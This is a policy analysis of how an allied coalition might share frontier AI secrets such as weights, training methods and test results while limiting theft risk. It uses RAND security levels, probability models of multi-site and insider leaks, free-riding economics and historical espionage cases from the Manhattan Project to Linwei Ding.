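# Sharing frontier AI secrets among allies while protecting model weights

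## What a coalition would share and who would try to steal it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies, the leading ones American, build them by training on very large amounts of data with thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on suitable hardware. Allied governments have started to ask which parts of this technology they may have. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, discussed a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced models from American firms such as Anthropic, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

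An ally that gets too little has reason to leave or to build its own systems, but sharing more with it adds buildings, networks and people through which a hostile intelligence service could reach the same secrets. Security specialists call the sum of these openings the attack surface.

Suppose the United States, the lead state in most proposals for a coalition, oversees the training of a model well ahead of anything in China, and five allies want a part in it. Britain, which has a government institute for testing frontier models, wants to test this one before release. Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms supply the chip industry, want to use the model in their ministries and companies. Canada offers researchers and wants them on the teams that design the next model. France offers money and electricity, and wants a copy of the weights in a French data centre, where no foreign government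 could switch it off. Each request would give different people access to a different secret, so each would carry different risks.

### Why strategists want allies inside

Money is the plainest reason for a coalition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that the chips, clusters and power supply for frontier training could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, and a coalition would spread the debt over several treasuries. Allies also have assets that the United States cannot easily replace. ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and companies in Japan and South Korea dominate the middle of the chip supply chain. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap power. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, make a similar case for pooling expertise,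 research results, energy and capital, but for a narrower, defensive partnership that would work out what hostile states could do with advanced AI and prepare countermeasures.

Belfield also argues that a project answering to several democratic governments would have more legitimacy and meet less objection than one answering to a single government or to shareholders. It might also frighten rivals less, because a leader who wanted to use the model for a surprise attack would have to persuade the partners. The pooled resources should also give the coalition a longer lead than the United States would have alone. Belfield values that lead partly because a project that is clearly ahead has time to test its models and secure its buildings before it moves on.

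Belfield thinks the allies have a credible alternative to bargain with, a joint project of their own that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent and European money. But he calls it second-best and notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence. The distribution of computing power makes the alternative look weaker still. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a report from Oxford, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so mid-sized economies must probably choose between depending on someone else's models and doing without. The allies probably have more leverage in refusing to cooperate, because a country that supplies chipmaking machines can slow an American project even if it cannot run one itself.

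Belfield concedes that including allies would make a project less secure. He ranks a purely national project as the most secure, an allied one second and private companies last. The ranking is his own judgement, and it assumes that the computing clusters would be on American soil, with American agencies protecting them. Granting the French request in the invented case would break that assumption.

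Security matters because a single theft could undo the coalition's main benefit. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary who steals weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage and make the race between states worse. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. If the coalition's lead gives it time to be careful, the case for a coalition depends on keeping its secrets, and a partner who adds six months of lead but gives thieves an easy way to reach the weights would leave everyone worse off.

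The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of documented thefts is limited evidence that none has occurred.

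### What there is to share

Wider sharing most directly threatens confidentiality, which is lost when someone learns or copies something they had no right to. A coalition also has to protect integrity, which is lost when someone tampers with a system, and availability, which is lost when someone disables it.

Test results seem the easiest thing to share. They show what a model can do, such as whether it helps a novice break into computer networks, and how well its safeguards hold. Belfield suggests that a coalition could show redacted results even to an adversary, as reassurance. Full results are more sensitive. Zelikow and colleagues want government testers to train and push models specifically for their capacity to do harm, to learn what an enemy might build. A complete record of that work would also be useful to the enemy.

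In the invented case, Japan and the Netherlands want to use the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's machines, and the user sends requests and receives answers without ever holding the weights. The provider can log the requests, limit them, or end the service. Hosted access does not rule out distillation, the training of another model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies part of its ability without stealing its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, but firms that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use have drawn complaints. Three American security agencies made that complaint in a joint advisory in September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI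 and Alibaba, and assess that these firms have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also believe that distillation greatly shortens the copier's development time. As with stolen weights, the fear is that competitors will catch up, though distillation is slower. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, the civilian cyber agency among the three, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reported.

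France wants licensed weights, which are copies that an approved body in a partner country holds under agreed security rules. Belfield compares the arrangement to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations while inspectors watch for diversion. The comparison makes the scheme look somewhat safer than it is, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

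Training code is the software that turns data and chips into a model. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, and much of its value lies in the algorithmic insights it contains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Insights are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a researcher can take one across a border without carrying any code. An ally can contribute money, machines or electricity without learning how the model works, but an ally that contributes talent has to see some of the secrets. The Canadians in the invented case, for example, could not do their jobs without knowing the insights.

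Training plans are secrets that are easy to overlook. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, how many chips it will need and what data it will use. A rival state that obtained these plans would learn how far ahead the coalition is and when its defenders will be busiest, even though an outsider cannot build a model from them.

### Why weights and insights differ in value

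Weights are the most valuable thing to steal for a thief who wants a frontier model quickly. They are the end product of the computing power, data and research that went into the model, so the thief can skip all of that work. RAND cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only two more things. One is the architecture, the arrangement of the model's parts, which might be possible to infer from the weights themselves. The other is enough chips for inference, the everyday running of a trained model, which is a real but modest requirement for a state. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a frontier-scale model that anyone may download, for which Moonshot AI, its developer, recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips for this work.

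A thief who steals an insight, such as a better training method, gets no working model but can apply the method to every later model they train, on their own hardware, for as long as the method stays ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this value "generative". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. A rival who had learned this technique before its inventors published it would have improved every language model it trained from then on. A stolen model, by comparison, is fixed and loses its advantage when the next generation arrives.

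Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. China has about a fifth of the American computing capacity on the Oxford figures. If algorithms still improved at that average rate, China could make up for this shortage by stealing about a year and a half of American methods that its developers lacked. This rough estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that Chinese developers could absorb all the methods at once and would not have found any of them independently.

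DeepSeek is the usual real-world example, though an ambiguous one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that its V3 and R1 models reportedly came close to leading American ones with about a tenth of the computing power and money, thanks at least in part to clever methods. They add that DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run. NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the result came from better ideas and how much from other companies' outputs.

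A thief needs chips, data and capable engineers to use a stolen training recipe, and without them can at best sell it to somebody who has them. Allies need these resources too, which proponents of generous sharing tend to overlook. A partner with no large computing cluster gains very little from the recipe for a frontier model, while sharing it increases the number of people who know it. Hosted access is probably both more useful to such a partner and safer.

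The two kinds of secret also leak differently. Weights take up on the order of terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, and most people who work with a model never need to read the raw file. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study said that a transformative one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Stealing the weights can also give the thief some of the know-how, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

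### The attackers and the matching levels of defence

Whether a secret is secure depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
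|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
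| OC4 | About 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading states |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few highest priorities of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

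The budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, less than it does from OC2 to OC3, but an OC4 operation also has a state behind it. The state provides legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and officers who recruit people as well as hackers who break into machines. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations in a year, so attacking all six governments in the invented case at once would take a small part of that capacity. Even the strongest states run only a handful of OC5 operations, and a coalition would face one only if a rival ranked the coalition's model near the top of its national priorities. Given what strategists say about the stakes, it would be rash to assume that no rival would do so. The budget figures may also understate the threat, since a state reuses tools and access that it has already paid for.

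Insiders can fall at different levels of this scale. An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or carelessly reveals a secret, and in a coalition that could be any partner's cleared officials, contractors or visiting scientists. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because they have few resources of their own and because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a criminal syndicate. That rating fits a disgruntled employee who acts alone, but it is too low for one whom a foreign service has bribed, blackmailed or planted, since the service brings OC4 or OC5 resources. SL3 therefore should not reassure anyone worried about an insider working for a foreign service.

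The definitions of the security levels become more cautious towards the top. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as "likely" able to thwart their attackers (at SL4, only "most standard operations"), but says only that one could plausibly claim this of SL5 systems. These are expert judgements, based on RAND's interviews with 32 specialists and its review of known attacks. The specialists agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower classes. The scale works well as a common vocabulary, but it gives no probabilities, so SL4 does not correspond to a measured failure rate.

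Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. It supplements the protection of weights, and at the top of the scale its measures cover where staff may live and travel. An organisation can choose different levels for different secrets. They give the example of a company that holds its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. That could be a poor choice for the invented coalition. If the weights never leave the United States but Canadian researchers go home knowing the methods, the secrets that cross the border have the weaker protection.

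## How each added partner changes the chance of a theft

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can steal it from any site that holds one. A coalition that keeps copies in several countries therefore has to defend every site, every year, and the risk of theft grows with each site it adds. The same reasoning applies to a secret training method stored on a laboratory's servers.

### The arithmetic of several sites

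Let p₁ be the chance that a thief breaks into the first site within a year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to the last site, n. The first site stays secure with probability 1 − p₁. If the sites are independent, so that a break-in at one makes a break-in at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all stay secure is the product of the separate chances. In every other case the thief gets in somewhere:

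chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, a lead site has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. The coalition then places copies at four partner sites, with yearly risks of 5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The chance that all five sites stay secure for the year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.62, so the chance of a theft is about 38 per cent. If the risks stay the same for three years, the chance that all five sites stay secure throughout is 0.62³, or about 0.24.

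| Sites that hold the weights (invented figures) | Theft within one year | Theft within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lead site alone | 5% | 14% |
| Lead site and four partners | 38% | 76% |
| The same five, with the weakest raised to the 5% standard | 27% | 61% |
| The same, without the weakest | 23% | 54% |

The lead state can reduce this risk very little by improving its own site. If it cut its own risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the yearly chance of a theft from at least one of the five sites would fall only from 38 to 36 per cent. Spending on the weakest site would reduce the risk far more. Once that site meets the 5 per cent standard, expelling the partner would lower the yearly chance by only another four points, and keeping an ally might be worth that much added risk.

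A security standard that is strict enough for the lead state alone is too lax for a coalition. If five sites each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each site would have to reduce its risk to about 1 per cent.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real sites, so the formula is much more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

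### Attackers who choose and flaws that sites share

The formula assumes that the attacker tries every site. That is reasonable for a leading state's ordinary operations, because it can run many of these. It has few top-priority operations, so it would have to choose targets for them, presumably the weakest sites.

Suppose the attacker in the example makes five independent attempts on the 20 per cent site instead of one attempt on each site. Its chance of success rises from 38 to 67 per cent, and good defences at the other sites do nothing to lower it. If the coalition then repairs the weakest site, the attacker can turn to the 10 per cent site, where five attempts give a 41 per cent chance of success, so the repair removes only part of the risk.

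Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, describe the same displacement in airline security, where when one airline improves its checks, terrorists become more likely to attack another. They cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103. By their account, the bomb travelled by air from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it reached Pan Am's aircraft, and the bombers presumably chose Malta because its checks were weaker than Pan Am's.

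The assumption that break-ins are independent is also doubtful, because allied sites are likely to run much of the same software. Correlation by itself lowers the chance of at least one theft, because break-ins tend to fall in the same years and leave more years with none. In the extreme case, where a safer site falls only when the weakest does, the total is 20 per cent. But shared software can also have a flaw that opens all five sites at once, which separate systems would not have. Adding a 10 per cent yearly chance that the attacker finds such a flaw to the example raises the total to 44 per cent and nearly triples the lead site's own risk, from 5 to more than 14 per cent. Common software may still be worth having if one expert team maintains it better than five national teams would maintain their own.

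Connected networks are harder to defend because, as Heal and Kunreuther point out, a hacker who enters at one weak point can often reach the rest fairly easily. A thief can therefore get into a site that holds weights through a partner that holds none. Such a connection raises the lead site's own p in the formula, and a coalition that counted only the sites holding weights would miss this increase.

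### How long a large group can keep a secret

Sites also differ in how many people work at them. If each cleared person has a small yearly chance p of giving the secret away, the same formula works for people instead of sites. The yearly risk for N people is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, though it is hard to find a believable value for p.

The best-known attempt is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. He treats the yearly chance of a leak from the whole group, φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, as a constant rate. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then L = 1 − e^(−φt), which approaches certainty over time.

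Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and a scandal over unsound forensic science at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for the smallest p that fitted.

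| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, the assumption most favourable to the conspirators. Even so, a group that wants to keep its chance of exposure below 5 per cent can have at most 2,531 members if the secret must last five years, 1,257 for ten years and 628 for twenty. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit drops to 42.

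That spread is too wide for planning. If a lead project has 1,000 people who know a secret method and its partners bring in 2,000 more, Grimes's lowest rate gives a risk over three years of about 1 per cent without the partners and 4 per cent with them. His highest rate gives 48 and 79 per cent. The model does support the modest conclusion that, while the risk is small, it grows in proportion to the number of people who know the secret, so tripling that number roughly triples the risk. Only people who know the secret add to the risk, which is the basic argument for dividing a programme into compartments.

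Critics have found two errors in Grimes's estimates that push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that never did, so the true leak rate could be lower. Grimes had conceded that this might bias his figure upwards, but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. Those headcounts are very generous. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher.

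Hagen also doubts that three such different cases belong in one sample. Researchers had published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, so the study was hardly a secret in the ordinary sense. He cites the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed these affairs were not conspirators, but replies on Grimes's behalf that they did at least work inside the institutions.

Grimes's paper also had a basic mathematical mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) accepted that his equations were wrong for groups that shrink as members die. This report uses his results for groups of constant size, which still stand.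 The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, defended the rest of the paper, arguing that three estimates of the leak rate were better than none.

The larger problem for a coalition is that Grimes modelled insiders exposing a secret, deliberately or by accident, whereas a spy passes it on without exposing it. He also left out discovery by outsiders. A recruited scientist can give documents to a foreign service for years while the secret appears safe, as Soviet agents did in the wartime atomic bomb project, and such a case would be recorded as a kept secret in Grimes's data. A hostile service also picks out the people it thinks it can turn, so the risk from a new group of staff depends more on its most vulnerable members than on its average member. On the other hand, people who work on a lawful defence project have less reason to blow the whistle than people who discover a crime.

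Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose, which is more encouraging for allies. A training method that gives an advantage for two years must stay secret for only two years. On Grimes's model, a group keeping a secret that long can be about two and a half times as large as one keeping it for five years.

### Why members underspend on security

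Partners can spend money to lower these risks, but each member's spending benefits all of them. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect members to contribute too little because each hopes the others will pay.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the strength of this temptation depends on how contributions combine. In the standard case, they add up. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the level of the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one stretch of a dyke. A coalition is close to the weakest-link case if its attacker always goes for the worst-defended copy.

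Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how much effort members then choose to make. Each member gains some value if the system stays secure and bears a cost for each unit of effort. Effort above the lowest level in the group adds no security, so no member exceeds that level. The members match one another up to the point where the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost stops, and that member's effort determines the security of the whole group. They may also settle at a lower level, even zero, because no member gains by raising its effort alone.

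A hypothetical example illustrates the loss. Five members each value the secret at 100. Each unit of effort removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk, and it costs four of the members 5 and the fifth member 20, perhaps because it has few trained staff. The fifth stops when the chance of theft has fallen to 20 per cent, and the others stop there too. If the five acted to maximise their combined benefit, they would reduce the chance to 8 per cent. That would leave the fifth member about 6 worse off and each of the others about 7 better off. The four could therefore compensate the fifth and keep most of their gain, so subsidising a weak partner's security can be cheaper than tolerating its weakness.

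Allies do not always underspend on security. Varian shows that members with identical costs and benefits choose exactly the level that is best for the group, however many they are. Hirshleifer found underspending "considerably moderated" under the weakest-link rule, because a member who shirks also reduces its own protection. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, participants shirked least under that rule. The danger comes from differences between members, which are large in a coalition of one superpower and several mid-sized states. Varian also finds that when costs vary, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive.

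If an attacker tries every site, ordinary free riding returns, even among identical members. In the five-site example, bringing the weakest site up to the 5 per cent standard raises the chance that the secret survives the year from 62 to 73 per cent. All five members benefit, but the site's owner pays the full cost and, if it considers only its own interests, counts only a fifth of the benefit.

A partner has even less reason to guard its copy of the weights if it expects someone else to lose them anyway. In Heal and Kunreuther's model of two airlines, the first should pay for security only if it costs less than p₁₁(1 − p₂₁)L, where p₁₁ is the chance that its own lapse destroys its own plane, p₂₁ is the chance that a bomb arrives from the other airline, and L is the loss. The first airline's precautions are therefore worth less as p₂₁ rises. In a computer network, the incentive to invest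 in protection approaches zero as the number of unprotected members grows.

Kunreuther and Heal (2003) find in *Interdependent Security* that, for a wide range of costs and risks, either all members of a group of identical members invest in security or none do. Heal and Kunreuther add that one strategically placed member can sometimes tip the rest into investing, or out of it, by changing its own policy. The lead state is the obvious candidate, especially if it makes each partner's access depend on that partner's security.

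Voluntary effort is a poor substitute for such a condition. Arce and Sandler (2001) note that even NATO members have followed their separate interests and reached worse results than they could have had together. Varian shows that strict liability, which would make whoever loses the secret pay for the damage, fails in the weakest-link case, where everyone's effort is needed. A rule of due care, under which a member pays only if it fell below an agreed standard, works better. A coalition would have to enforce the standard before any theft, because payment can't undo a rival's knowledge of a training method, and the victim may never learn which site the thief used. This suggests setting a common minimum standard, inspecting sites against it, and withholding the secret from any site that fails.

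### Sharing compared with separate projects

A coalition with a 38 per cent yearly risk of theft is much less secure than a lead site with 5 per cent, but that comparison assumes that the excluded allies do without frontier AI. They may instead build their own models because of concerns about dependence and trust, quite possibly at sites with worse defences.

Suppose the excluded allies build two frontier models, each at a site with a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one frontier model is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 39 per cent, slightly more than under the five-site coalition. If there is only an even chance that the allies build them, the average risk is 22 per cent, and sharing copies with everyone is clearly more dangerous.

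The allies' own models would also have to be better than what the thief already runs, or stealing them would not reduce the coalition's lead. The allies have far less computing capacity than the United States, so a model they built independently would probably be some way behind American models. That weakens the security case for giving allies copies of the weights.

The case for a merged project is much stronger if merging closes sites. In one hypothetical case, the allies give up their own plans, send money and staff to a single American site, and use the model remotely, and the extra staff raise that site's yearly risk of theft from 5 to 8 per cent. The merger is then safer than exclusion if the allies would otherwise have had more than about a 9 per cent chance of building the two models. If a theft from the allies would do only half as much damage, the threshold is about 18 per cent,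 which is still low. Belfield prefers a project roughly like this and warns that spreading its computing over several countries would weaken information security.

Partners may lower the risk in another way, because their intelligence services can notice an operation that American agencies miss. Belfield lists the long history of intelligence sharing among Britain, Canada and the United States among the things those allies would bring. This could be valuable at a single site, where a modest improvement might cancel the risk from extra staff. It is very unlikely to be enough for the five-site coalition, which would have to cut the risk at every site by almost nine-tenths to return to 5 per cent.

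The lead state also starts with more than one site to defend, and the yearly risk at each may be above 5 per cent. Several American companies hold frontier weights, and in 2024 Belfield judged that none was yet secure against criminal syndicates or insiders. If three companies each run a yearly risk of 20 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is already 49 per cent. Replacing their sites with the coalition's five would lower it to 38 per cent, but running both sets of sites would raise it to 68 per cent. Belfield would merge the remaining private and national projects into the joint one only in the fourth of five phases, after a pilot and a larger successor. A coalition that followed this order would have to defend the old and new sites together until the merger, so its risk would be highest during that period.

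## Spies and leakers in past allied programmes

Past allied programmes offer real cases of theft, though nobody can measure the risk at a future coalition's sites. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs and took in British scientists from late 1943. Soviet intelligence had both American and British agents in it. Historians have identified more American spies than British ones at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. But the British group there was so small that, even with only one known spy, its proportion of known spies was far higher.

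### British spies in the atomic project

Klaus Fuchs was probably the most damaging of them. He was a German physicist who joined the German Communist Party in 1930 and fled to England in 1933, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working on Britain's own bomb project, wanted to hire him, but officials at first said Peierls could not tell Fuchs what the work was about. Peierls answered that Fuchs would then be useless and that there was "no half-way house", as Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes him. Fuchs eventually got his clearance. Coldspur, an independent researcher's blog, argues that Fuchs started work before the checks were complete, and that some officers of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, were later horrified.

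British vetting at the time mostly meant asking MI5 whether it had anything against a person, and it did have something against Fuchs. Paul Reynolds of the BBC, who read the MI5 files after their release, found that information from Germany had identified Fuchs as a Communist Party member, but nobody investigated him properly. Roger Hollis, one of the MI5 officers who handled the case, wrote that he saw nothing to suggest espionage.

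American officials relied on Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* recounts that Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to join their atomic programmes. Fuchs crossed the Atlantic with the British mission. British representatives assured General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that British security had cleared every member, and Groves accepted this. From August 1944 Fuchs worked at Los Alamos on the theory of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. He gave his Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Before he visited the United States again in November 1947, a British office requested his clearance by letter, and the American Atomic Energy Commission granted it by letter 16 days later.

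In 1949 the American Venona project, which decrypted Soviet intelligence cables, turned up a source whose details fitted Fuchs, by then a senior scientist at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. According to the National Archives, the investigation produced no evidence of its own, so his conviction rested entirely on his confession. He pleaded guilty and received the maximum sentence of 14 years on 1 March 1950 (FCO Historians, *What's the context?*, 2020). He admitted to spying since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, but a Soviet intelligence document cited by Spartacus Educational puts his recruitment in August 1941. Either way, he was already a Soviet spy when Britain sent him to the United States.

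Britain cleared Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and Communist, for its atomic project and sent him to the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. From there he also visited the American reactor laboratory in Chicago. In 1945 he gave Soviet military intelligence tiny samples of enriched uranium and reports on reactor work. His spying came to light by luck when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that September with documents that pointed to him. British police arrested May in March 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

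Donald Maclean had worked for Soviet intelligence since the mid-1930s, when he joined the British Foreign Office, which relied on interviews and references and did no real vetting. He served at the embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, and in his last years there he handled British business on the Combined Policy Committee, through which the allies managed atomic cooperation. He had no scientific training and could not have described a bomb, but through this work he learned about uranium supplies and what the allies were willing to tell each other, and he received a pass to the Atomic Energy Commission's headquarters. Officials in a coalition sharing AI secrets would also have to see plans of this kind. Venona again provided the lead, but Maclean fled to Moscow in May 1951, just before MI5 meant to question him.

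### American spies at Los Alamos

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. American security officers cleared him although he had been a Communist as a student. He worked on implosion experiments, and in October 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Venona, the American programme for reading Soviet cables, led the FBI to him by about 1950, but he did not confess, and the government would not reveal the programme in court. Nobody ever charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in 1995.

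David Greenglass, also a Communist with an American clearance, was an army machinist who helped make parts for the explosive charges around the plutonium. He passed on rough sketches of the charges and a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism, partly through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to the courier Harry Gold, and Gold's confession led it to Greenglass in June 1950. Greenglass received a 15-year sentence after testifying against his sister and brother-in-law, who were both executed.

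A closed American project would therefore still have lost the idea of the implosion bomb. However, Hall's information was much less complete than Fuchs's, and having a second source let Soviet scientists compare the two accounts and rule out a false design planted by the FBI.

### How much time the Soviet programme saved

Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. Historians disagree about how much time the espionage saved. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies a saving of two to three years. In 1951, a US congressional committee had estimated a saving of at least 18 months.

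Michael Gordin is more sceptical. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) he describes how Soviet scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data because their leaders feared disinformation. He leaves open whether the data saved the Soviet programme any time, but accepts that it greatly reduced uncertainty. Some of the help was also public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project, which Soviet engineers used as a checklist of the problems they would have to solve.

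Holloway's figure is an informed guess, since nobody can rerun the Soviet programme without its spies. Still, checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some time. Even Gordin's account would worry a coalition with a secret training method, because a rival that knew the method worked could commit its chips to it straight away instead of spending months on approaches that fail.

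### Later leaks from shared intelligence

The later cases come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members share far more material with far more people than the Manhattan Project did.

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer with top-secret clearance, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and offered to sell secrets. For more than four years he copied material at an intelligence centre in Halifax and sent it to Russian military intelligence for about 3,000 dollars a month. His post gave him access to Stone Ghost, an American-run network that links the Five Eyes countries' agencies, and much of what he sold therefore belonged to Canada's allies. Canadian police arrested him in January 2012, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

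Americans have also leaked their allies' secrets. Edward Snowden administered computer systems in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency, and a private firm had carried out his latest background check for the American government. In 2013 he gave journalists a very large collection of files. A British official later told a court that it included about 58,000 British intelligence documents. Nobody caught Snowden; he revealed his own name days after the first articles appeared.

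Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, kept computer networks running at an intelligence unit. The US military had given him a top-secret clearance despite a school suspension over violent remarks. From 2022 he posted classified material, including reports on Ukraine and on American allies, to an online chat group he wanted to impress. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents spread to public websites, and he received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

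### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

The most relevant case for AI involves trade secrets rather than government secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He needed no government clearance, so only Google vetted him. His job, helping the company's AI chips run efficiently, gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware and software of Google's supercomputing centres. He took no model weights, but according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets about the chips, the network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

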